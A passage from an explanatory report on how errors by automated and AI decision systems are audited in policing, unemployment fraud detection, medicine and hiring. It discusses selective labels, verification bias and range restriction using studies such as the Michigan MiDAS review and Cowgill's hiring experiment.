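The fourteen people also had unusually good evidence of their innocence. An innocent man who was at home alone, or who lives near the scene and looks like the culprit, may be unable to prove it. If he pleads guilty, his case will look like a success for the software. Other false matches draw no attention because a detective drops the lead before making an arrest. When the software misses a culprit whose photograph is in the database (a false negative), the only trace may be an unsolved crime.

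Someone who can prove his innocence may still be unable to show that software led to his arrest. Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* reports that only a later internal investigation revealed that officers in Orlando had used face recognition to find Beau Burgess. In Williams's case, the bank investigator told police in the first county about the software but wrote to police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized", so their files would not have shown an auditor that software was involved. Police reports drafted by AI raise a similar problem, which a later section covers.

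Most of the known victims of these arrests are Black. Yu and Wessler link this to studies that found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and the youngest and oldest adults. But Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in the latest federal tests. The fourteen cases don't show how much of the pattern comes from the software. That would require knowing how often police search for suspects from each group, whose photographs are in the databases, and what officers do with a match.

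### Michigan's fraud findings

The audits described so far depended on somebody noticing a particular case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency instead reviewed tens of thousands of its own decisions, including those that nobody had contested. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it had used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to penalize them. MiDAS followed fixed rules, rather than learning from data as today's AI systems do, and decided many cases with no human involvement.

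Much of the trouble arose because employers reported wages for a whole quarter and the agency spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 for every week, so she appears to have worked during the eight weeks for which she reported no earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

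The agency's first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. The agency reversed 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then called for a review of every case the computer had decided. The agency pledged to review the remaining cases, including those in which staff had played some part. It conducted this review itself and finished in August 2017.

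| Unappealed fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then handled by staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The first two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The overall share is based on the 43,928 reversals reported in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The review did not include another 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals, so an auditor who looked only at appeals would have missed all 43,928 reversals.

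The reversal rate fell from 93% to 70% mostly because the completed review added the staff-handled cases, which the agency reversed less often. The fall from 93% to 85% for fully automated findings is harder to explain. If the first batch is part of the 40,195 and its results stood, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the other 17,768. The first batch may have contained weaker cases. The agency may also have reclassified some cases, since its count of staff-handled cases fell from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August.

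The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows what the reviewers relied on. By then they had checked 14,454 staff-handled cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and many employers did not cooperate. Another 15% of the reversals were based on information the agency obtained by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% on documents that reached the file after the decision. In 5%, the claimant had not been overpaid, which rules out fraud.

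The review shows that the agency had no adequate basis for most of its fraud findings, but it doesn't show that 70% of the claimants had reported everything correctly. A dishonest claimant whose employer ignored the agency's letter would also have had her finding reversed. The agency also says that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. Since the agency was judging its own work and had to refund penalties after some reversals, it had little reason to exaggerate the reversal rate, though it was also under heavy political pressure to correct its mistakes.

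The reversal rate may have been lower for staff-handled cases because investigators caught many of the computer's mistakes, or because those cases were stronger from the start, since the agency presumably did not choose them at random. A later section discusses how to separate the two explanations. A human check also adds less than it seems to when the human uses the same faulty method as the machine, and investigators could do little about the main error while they accepted the averaged wages.

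An audit on this scale was possible because the agency still had the case files and because a fixed rule produces the same kind of error every time, so a reviewer who understood the averaging could look for it in thousands of cases. A learned model may fail in ways that can't be described so simply. The agency's accounts had also given good reason to check its findings, although they couldn't show which ones were wrong. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service.

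### Predictions of danger

Michigan's reviewers were asking about past events, so there was a correct answer even when no wage records existed. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, however, has to make a prediction. According to Liu and colleagues, more than 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a computed risk assessment. These tools typically predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released.

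When judges release people before trial, court records show who came back for their hearings. New crimes are harder to verify because many never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. When judges detain people, no one can observe whether they would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines whose outcomes are observed.

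Releasing a defendant can reveal that a judgment of "not dangerous" was wrong, but detention hides mistaken judgments of "dangerous". A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore hear about releases that went badly but never about needless detention. DNA testing of convicts has the opposite limitation, since it can reveal wrongful convictions but not wrongful acquittals. Observing the outcomes that detention hides requires releasing people whom the experts wanted to hold. A later section covers statistical ways to estimate those outcomes.

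The US Supreme Court caused something close to this in 1966. Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence had ended in 1961, but New York kept him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners under a procedure that gave him less protection than other patients had. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the court ruled that this violated his right to equal treatment. The state then moved 967 patients in the same position to ordinary mental hospitals, and some later returned to the community. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, recalls that two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. Steadman took part in the follow-up, which found that roughly one in five patients was assaultive.

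This was a natural experiment because the ruling applied to the 967 patients as a group, not just to those whom doctors considered safest. The results suggest that the psychiatrists had greatly overestimated the danger.

A closer look at 98 patients who reached the community shows that the results depend heavily on how violence is measured. Police arrested 20 of them, but only seven for violence against another person. Seven others behaved violently but were returned to hospital instead of being arrested. Counting arrests would therefore have missed half of the 14 violent patients and included 13 people arrested for something else. Age and criminal record separated the patients fairly well, since 11 of the 14 were among the 36 patients who were under fifty and had a more serious record. But detaining all 36 would have included 25 people with no recorded violence after their release.

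The experiment has limits. These were middle-aged people who had spent an average of 14 years in institutions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a 25-year-old defendant would behave. Some may have been dangerous when the psychiatrists assessed them and become less so with age. Staff at the ordinary hospitals, rather than the Supreme Court, decided who would go home, and they could keep patients who worried them. The 98 had therefore been selected a second time, and the rate of violence in the community might have been higher if everyone had left.

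Other studies supported the main finding, though not uniformly. Researchers did a similar follow-up in Pennsylvania after a 1971 ruling. Steadman quotes a 1981 review of the early research, which concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence among institutionalised patients. A Californian comparison was more favourable to clinicians. Of the patients they had committed for a further 180 days as dangerous, 61% later assaulted someone, compared with 26% of a matched group, although the difference emerged only after the first year.

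By 2000, researchers had largely switched from asking whether someone was dangerous to estimating the probability of violence. Steadman describes a study of 939 discharged psychiatric patients whom researchers interviewed every ten weeks. About 19% were violent in the first 20 weeks after discharge. A series of questions sorted most of the patients into high-risk groups, in which 45% were violent on average, and low-risk groups, in which 5% were. One patient's behaviour can't prove a 45% forecast wrong, so an auditor has to check whether about 45 in every 100 such patients become violent. The auditor can do this only for patients whom hospitals discharge.

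## What can reveal errors in medicine?

An auditor can often compare an old medical decision with a later fact without collecting anything new. A doctor who sends a patient home with an undetected tumour often finds out, unlike a judge who detains a defendant and never learns how he would have behaved if released. The tumour keeps growing whatever the doctor believed, and patients come back. Hospitals also store scans, tissue samples and notes for their own reasons, and an auditor can use these records.

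The table lists five sources of such facts. A false alarm is a disease that doctors suspected but the patient did not have, and a missed case is one that they overlooked.

| Later evidence | Errors it exposes | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue result, from a pathologist who examines a sample | False alarms, among patients whom doctors sent for a biopsy | Missed cases, because nobody takes tissue from a patient who seems healthy |
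| Repeat scan | Missed disease that has grown since | Disease that has not changed, and patients who don't return |
| Disease registry, which collects diagnoses from a whole region | Missed cases that any hospital in the region diagnosed later | Disease that nobody has diagnosed yet |
| Later admission | Missed cases that became emergencies, and some wrong predictions | Patients who recovered anyway, died at home or went to another hospital |
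| Autopsy | Missed and mistaken diagnoses in people who died | Errors in everyone who survived |

Biopsies therefore have the same blind spot as DNA tests of convicts.

Later hospital admissions are plentiful but hard to use as evidence of error. *AI Monitoring*, a post by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would soon be readmitted, so that staff could intervene early. The model ranked patients by risk well enough to pass the usual accuracy test. An oversight committee then asked how often its alerts were correct, and the answer was less than half the time. As with the sepsis warnings, some of those alerts may have looked false only because staff acted on them and prevented a readmission. Answering the committee's question also requires linking each prediction to what happened afterwards, and IHI reports that most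 health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor outcomes thoroughly.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening is unusually easy to audit. Programmes invite all the women in an age group, keep their scans and invite the women again after a year or two. Cancer registries record most of the cancers that doctors diagnose in the meantime.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of more than 250,000 scans, counts a woman as having had cancer if a pathologist confirmed it within 24 months of the scan, and as healthy if she went 24 months without a diagnosis. By this reference standard, the first radiologist to read each scan caught 63.7% of the cancers. The full procedure, with two readers and a way of settling their disagreements, caught 73.9%.

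The standard is less fair to the AI in the study. The researchers ran the software on stored scans, after radiologists had decided which women to call back for tests. Suppose the software marked a tumour that both radiologists had missed and that nobody diagnosed for another three years. No pathologist would have examined any tissue at the time, so the software's correct answer would count as a false alarm. This is verification bias, which arises when only a non-random subset of cases gets the test that establishes the truth.

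Cases missed in breast screening show up mainly as interval cancers, which are diagnosed before the next screening round or, if a woman has had her last scheduled screening, within two years of it. If a woman gets the all-clear in January and a biopsy of a lump she finds the following winter shows cancer, somebody should look at the January scan again. The radiologists may not be to blame, because some interval cancers weren't visible on the earlier scan. But the number of interval cancers doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, and it includes cancers in women nobody had suspected of being ill.

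*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to judge an AI system. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, the AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

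| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (approximate) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (approximate) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The approximate counts come from the published rates and two groups of about 53,000 women each. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without a known cancer whom screening cleared.

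Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than the standard method, and it did. The evidence for a difference in sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time.

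With AI, radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, which leaves about 65 in the control group unaccounted for. Chance may explain some of them. The rest were probably still in the women's bodies at the end of the two years, either growing too slowly for anyone to notice or so harmless that nobody ever would.

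The interval count therefore misses slow cancers, so a sensitivity based on it is too high. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found about 62% of them rather than 73.8%. The AI group's figure is also too high, because AI-supported reading must have missed some slow cancers too.

The calculation also counts overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, as a success. A pathologist can confirm that such a tumour is cancer, but not that the woman needed the diagnosis. If all 65 were harmless, the AI's improved sensitivity score would have come mostly from finding cancers that did not need to be found.

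An expert panel considers this unlikely. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites as a sign of real benefit that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The invasive tumours do count against the most worrying explanation, since many harmless cancers are in situ, meaning they have not spread into surrounding tissue. But an AI that was good at spotting slow-growing cancers would also find small tumours with clear lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues offer some better evidence. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI helped radiologists catch some dangerous tumours early.

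The next screening round could show whether the control group's missing cancers turn up, but not which of them were harmless, because screening would find those too. Researchers would have to follow both groups for many years to find that out.

Auditors can also run newer software on the old scans of women who turned out to have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this in Norway with two versions of the same product. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the rates were 45.0% and 44.5%. An auditor who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had found would have reported a clear improvement, although the software had become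 no better at detecting interval cancers.

### Autopsy, the older counterpart of DNA

*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. His mother, who answered for him, said he had had very similar pain the year before, which doctors had diagnosed as a kidney stone. The physician settled on the same diagnosis, painkillers helped, and the man went home. His mother found him unresponsive the next morning, and an autopsy revealed a perforated stomach ulcer.

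The ulcer was evidence independent of both the family's account and the physician's theory. Doctors have used autopsies to check their diagnoses against such evidence for far longer than courts have used DNA to check their verdicts. But a pathologist has to examine a body before the funeral, whereas a laboratory can test a stored swab decades later.

In *Closing the gap*, Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues (2026) report that roughly 20–30% of autopsies reveal a major diagnostic discrepancy, and that this share has stayed fairly stable despite better scans and laboratory tests. How alarming this is depends on what counts as an error. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* describes an intensive care unit where autopsies contradicted the doctors' diagnoses in 23.1% of cases. The discrepancy concerned the cause of death in 10.1% of cases, and only 2.3% fell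 into the most serious class, in which a correct diagnosis would probably have changed the outcome. Shojania adds that some missed diagnoses may not be anyone's fault.

Doctors often request an autopsy because a death puzzles them, so these figures don't give the error rate for all deaths, and many doctors dismiss them for this reason. Shojania's team tested the objection by comparing many studies with different autopsy rates. If doctors pick the puzzling cases, a hospital that examines one death in twenty should find errors in a larger share of its autopsies than a hospital that examines nearly every death, including the straightforward ones. The researchers modelled how the error rate changed with the autopsy rate, adjusting for year, country and type of patient. They then used the model to estimate the error rate if pathologists examined every death.

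By this method, a modern American hospital that autopsied everyone who died would find a major error in about 8% of cases. At an autopsy rate close to the national average, it would find one in almost a quarter of autopsies. The rate of major errors had been falling since 1960 but was still at least 8%.

Shojania concludes that doctors are overconfident about their ability to choose the unresolved cases, and cites two studies in which doctors could hardly predict which autopsies would bring surprises. But the threefold gap between the two estimates suggests that doctors do select doubtful cases to a considerable extent. However, the estimate for a 100% autopsy rate is an extrapolation, because few hospitals have come close to that rate. An auditor may not need to examine every case. The intensive care study cites an earlier conclusion by Shojania and others that examining 30–40% of deaths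 in intensive care units is enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

Almost no hospital reaches that level today. *The evolution of postmortem investigation* reports that American hospitals performed autopsies in about half of deaths in the 1950s and in 7.4% by 2020, and that the British rate is now below 1%. In 1971 the body that accredits American hospitals stopped requiring a minimum number of autopsies. Families sometimes refuse, autopsies cost money, and some doctors fear that a missed diagnosis will lead to a lawsuit.

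At a teaching hospital in El Paso, Texas, where Partida Contreras and colleagues examined the records of 4,229 deaths, the autopsy rate fell from 3.9% in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025. Refusals were not the main reason, since the share of deaths for which the hospital obtained consent stayed between about 7% and 9%. But in 2019 the hospital performed 14 autopsies after 27 consents, and in 2025 it performed four after 48. Many of the consent forms lacked a signature or a date of birth, or gave the wrong reason for the request. Anyone checking an AI's diagnoses against the hospital's 2025 autopsies would have had only four cases to use, out of about 700 deaths.

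### Suspected heart attacks

When a patient arrives with chest pain, doctors record the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG). An ECG can suggest a blocked artery, but confirming one requires catheterization, an invasive test in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Doctors reserve it for patients they are worried about, so no one learns for certain whether the others had a blockage. An insurer's refusal to pay for a test can also leave a diagnosis unconfirmed; a later section covers these denials.

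This is another case of the selective labels problem. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show that the problem can have worse effects than making an AI's results uncertain. They used records from an American emergency department, where 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days and 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. They trained three AI models on the ECGs of the catheterized patients to predict who would later have a stent or bypass surgery, which they treated as a sign of a blocked artery.

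The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Among the catheterized patients, the three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770, which is respectable.

For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, which was whether the patient had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. This happened after 12.7% of the untested visits. On this outcome, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which means they tended to give higher risks to patients who would be fine than to those who would not. An audit limited to patients with a confirmed diagnosis would have approved all three models.

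The reversal happens because some dangerous heart conditions do not show on an ECG. Doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have a blocked artery, and doctors test 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950. Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, 200 have a blocked artery, and doctors test 150 of those 200 and 350 of the other 800.

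| Share with a blocked artery (invented example) | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 20% |
| Tested patients | 50% | 30% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 10% |

A model that uses only ECGs as input and is trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk for patients with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones. This is correct for tested patients but backwards for untested patients, for whom a hospital would most want a warning.

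The researchers checked this explanation with a second set of records, from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had their arteries examined. They trained a separate model for each type of heart trouble and tested the models on the untested Americans. The models trained on types of heart attack that more often show on an ECG did reasonably well, scoring from 0.680 to 0.709. The model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients to whom it assigned the lowest risk, 34.3% had a cardiac event or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth to whom it assigned the highest.

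The 30-day outcome is an imperfect measure of blocked arteries, as Schubert and colleagues stress. Some patients with a blockage had no event within a month, and some events had other causes. These mismatches could make a good model look mediocre, but it is harder to see how they could produce such a steep slope in the wrong direction. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only deaths.

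A formula, explained in a later section, can correct for selective testing. In the researchers' simulation, however, weighting the patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the reversal. The correction worked only when it used the true chance that doctors would test each patient, including the part that depended on information the model was not given. An auditor would therefore need to know what had worried the doctors.

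Some invasive breast tumours are hard to see on a mammogram, and doctors find them through other scans or a physical examination. If developers train an AI on mammograms labelled using biopsy results, a few of the images labelled "cancer" may show nothing unusual.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

If a heart patient isn't tested, a collapse a week later can still show that the prediction was wrong. After a cardiac arrest, acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from discovering that it was wrong. Patients whose hearts have been restarted often remain in a coma, and somebody has to judge whether the brain will recover. If the judgment is that it won't, doctors and family may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the records show a correct prediction even if the patient could have recovered.

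Suppose an AI predicts that none of 100 comatose patients will wake up, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. The AI will appear to have been right about all of them, even if 20 would have recovered. If developers train the next version on these records, its predictions will be just as pessimistic.

One way to avoid this circularity is to look at places where doctors rarely withdraw life support, such as South Korea and Italy. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients in two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support at least three days after cardiac arrest because they expected severe brain damage. They then looked for Korean and Italian patients with a similar age, medical history and test results, and compared how many in each group could live independently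 six months later.

European guidelines list several signs of a poor outlook, such as particular findings on a brain scan. Among matched patients with at least two of these signs, nobody in any country made a good recovery. Between 15% and 25% of such patients in Korea and Italy survived, all with severe disabilities. So when doctors based a prediction of a poor outcome on at least two signs, it seems to have been accurate, not just self-fulfilling.

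The result was different when the researchers matched patients regardless of how many signs they had. At most one of the 298 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support recovered well (0.3%), compared with 18% of the matched Koreans and, in a smaller comparison, 26% of the matched Italians. Since nobody with two signs recovered, all the good recoveries came from patients whose outlook had been unclear. Doctors had withdrawn life support from many such patients, as only 303 of the original 497 are known to have had two signs. The doctors at the bedside may have noticed something that isn't in the records, in which case the matched patients were healthier than those whose life support was withdrawn, but this difference would have to explain a very large gap in recovery.

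The matching gives a rate for a group but can't show which patients would have woken up. To assess individual cases, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) used expert reviews of all 1,431 patients at one American hospital who had died after a withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four specialists met by video for an hour at a time, saw each patient's history and original brain scans, and could ask for anything else in the file. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven answers that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. The work took 38 experts a total of 1,032 hours.

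In 63.8% of the deaths, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of surviving. All the experts thought so in only 15.9% of the deaths, and they disagreed in 47.9%. Every expert put the chance below 10% in 85.8% of the deaths, and the typical estimate was under 1%, so the 63.8% figure does not mean that most of these patients would have lived.

If anything, these estimates are probably too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, and the studies of hindsight described earlier suggest that this would make death seem more inevitable. Specialists who worked at the hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders did. They may have understood the cases better, or been reluctant to think that their colleagues had given up too soon.

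*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the experts' answers to examine AI predictions. Its 2,497 patients came from the same hospital. For 1,068 of them, the records show whether the brain recovered. For the other 1,429, nobody can know whether it would have, because 867 died after doctors withdrew life support and 562 died of organ failure or another arrest.

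A developer can handle the unknown cases in several ways, each with a drawback. Counting them all as failures to recover teaches the AI to predict when doctors give up. Leaving them out trains the AI on a group in which 68% of patients recovered, although most of the excluded patients were in much worse condition. Shen and colleagues tried leaving them out, and then tried a third approach in which the model also learned to match the experts' estimates.

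On the patients with known outcomes, the two models had almost identical AUROC scores, 0.882 and 0.884. On the unknown cases, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points on average, and the second model's by about five. The first model predicted much higher chances of recovery. The second was closer to the experts, but it also gave low chances to patients who did recover, and its probabilities for the known cases were much less accurate. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how patients are ranked.

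Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth, so they cannot say which model was right about the patients who died. A hospital choosing between the two models by AUROC would see no difference, even though the models' predictions for those patients were at least 35 percentage points apart on average.

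## What can reveal errors in hiring?

When a company rejects a good programmer, she takes a job elsewhere, and the company never learns how well she would have worked. An employer notices many of its false positives (hiring people who can't do the job), because bad hires cause trouble, but almost none of its false negatives (rejecting people who can). Judges have the same problem with defendants they detain. Hiring has the added difficulty that even a new employee's performance is usually a matter of a manager's opinion.

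Those opinions also cover a narrow group. Employers sometimes use performance ratings to transfer people who can't do the job, according to *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. An auditor who arrives later finds ratings mainly for people who were good enough to stay.

Rejected applicants can seldom point out the mistakes either, because they don't know how they would have done and employers rarely explain a rejection.

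### Unequal selection and mistaken rejection

Without knowing anything about applicants' ability, an auditor can check whether a hiring process selects some groups more often than others. If software passes 30% of the men who apply and 15% of the women, the company's own records are enough to show the difference. The lawsuit against the software company Workday, covered in a later section, is about this kind of disparity.

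Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared AI and human selection by advertising real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. 1,019 applicants recorded answers to a set of interview questions, which a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored. Men were 59% of these applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top-scoring quarter and 48% of the AI's. Applicants from under-represented minorities, most of them Black or Hispanic, were 32% of the group, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's.

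These figures show that switching from recruiters to the AI would change who is shortlisted, but they don't show which shortlist has the better workers. A lottery would select men and women at about the same rate and still reject most of the best applicants. To find mistaken rejections, an auditor needs evidence of how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### What employees can show about everyone else

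Employers often test a hiring score by checking whether the employees who scored highest also perform best. This can make a useful score look almost worthless, a problem researchers call range restriction. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* notes that performance ratings exist only for people who got the job. If the employer hired on the score, all of those people scored well, so the differences in their performance come mostly from things the score doesn't measure.

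Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The company hires the top scorers, whose scores are only half as spread out as those of all applicants. Among them, the correlation is about 0.28. The formula, which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use in an equivalent form in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, is:

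r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Here R is the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and r is the same correlation among the people the company hired. The ratio u is the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. In the example, uR is 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.25. The expression under the root is 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.8125, and its square root is about 0.90. Dividing 0.25 by 0.90 gives 0.28.

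*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the effect in real data from people who took both of the main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 51% of the original and the correlation falls to 0.43, compared with the 0.41 predicted by the formula.

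The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. An auditor who makes this mistake may conclude that a company rejected people using a meaningless score.

Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of R, but can easily overcorrect. The formula assumes that the employer selected people on that score alone, a situation Le and Schmidt (2006) call rare. Suppose the employer instead chose people by interview, and the auditor is testing a separate ability score. The spread of ability scores then shrinks much less. Sackett and colleagues calculate that it would usually stay at 90% of the original or more. With a u of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.28 implies a correlation of only about 0.31 among all applicants, not 0.50. They conclude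 that earlier research had overstated the correlations for many selection methods, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

Even with a correct R, a company can estimate only how many rejections were mistaken, not which ones. Suppose R is 0.50, scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and the company hires the 250 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants. It would hire about 120 of the 250 applicants who would have performed best and reject the other 130. This calculation also assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among rejected applicants as among employees. A similar assumption failed badly for the AI models that ranked untested heart patients backwards.

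### Giving rejected applicants a chance

A safer way to find errors is to accept some of the rejected applicants and see how they do. A Texas medical school had to do this in 1979, when the state legislature told it to take 50 more students after it had chosen a class of 150. The school took them from the applicants it had interviewed and rejected. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul et al., 1987) found that these students did about as well as the others in medical school and in their first year of training afterwards.

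No AI was involved, but the case tests the kind of human judgment that employers now compare with AI. The students' academic and clinical performance, and whether they finished, served as a proxy for the truth. If the teachers shared the interviewers' tastes, this measure should have favoured the students the interviewers had preferred, yet no clear difference appeared. However, medical schools try to get every student through, which can hide real differences in ability, and 50 students are too few to reveal small differences.

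*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment that deliberately created a similar opportunity. A large company trained an algorithm on four years of applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would receive an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 whose predicted chance of an offer was at least 10%. The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of the 800, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as though a recruiter had chosen everyone who was interviewed.

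Recruiters working as usual interviewed about half and rejected about 30% of the flagged candidates. The rest withdrew. The guarantee therefore raised the share who got an interview by 30 percentage points. Dividing the resulting rise in the share who passed by those 30 points gives the pass rate of the flagged candidates whom recruiters would have rejected, which was 37%. By the company's own standard, more than a third of these rejections were therefore mistakes. These candidates were also 14% more likely to pass than the flagged candidates whom recruiters chose to interview.

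Here, passing the interviews and receiving an offer served as a proxy for ground truth. This favours the algorithm, because the company had trained it to predict those outcomes, while recruiters may have been looking for people who would do the job well. But the proxy could also favour the recruiters. Much of the algorithm's advantage came from candidates without elite degrees, referrals or experience, and if interviewers shared the recruiters' doubts about such candidates, they would have failed some good ones.

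Cowgill therefore also looked at how much code the new employees wrote and deleted. Those whom only the algorithm had selected were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may need fewer. But the company did not reward people for the number of lines, and colleagues reviewed each contribution, so employees had little reason to pad their work.

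The experiment can't give an error rate for all rejections, because the great majority of the 40,000 applicants were rejected by both the algorithm and the recruiters and never got an interview. A random check would have had to include some of them, because it establishes the truth for cases chosen at random, whatever the decision was.

Cowgill also tested whether recruiters could serve as a check on the algorithm. Among flagged candidates who had not withdrawn, recruiters approved 60% when they didn't know the algorithm's choice and 85% when they did. When they knew the choice, their ratings added nothing to the algorithm's score as a predictor of who would pass.

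Interviewing applicants purely at random would take a lot of staff time. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) proposes an algorithm that is more selective about which unlikely candidates to interview. Suppose it estimates that two applicants each have a 20% chance of getting the job. It has data on thousands of people like the first, so the true figure is probably between 18% and 22%. It has data on few people like the second, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 35%. The algorithm ranks applicants by the top of this range, so it picks the second, and it uses the result to improve its later estimates. A standard algorithm ranks applicants by the 20% alone. If its initial estimate for some kind of applicant is too low, it may never select one for an interview and so never correct the mistake.

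The researchers tested both kinds of algorithm on past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American firm. The firm had kept its records of rejected applicants, which not every employer does. A later section covers California's rule on keeping such records.

| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of selected applicants whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
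| Black or Hispanic share of selected applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

In this simulation, exploring lowered the share of successful candidates by five percentage points compared with the standard algorithm, but the share was still far above the recruiters'. The standard algorithm had the highest share of successful candidates, but it selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. An auditor who checked only selection rates, or only the quality of the people selected, would have missed one of these two facts.

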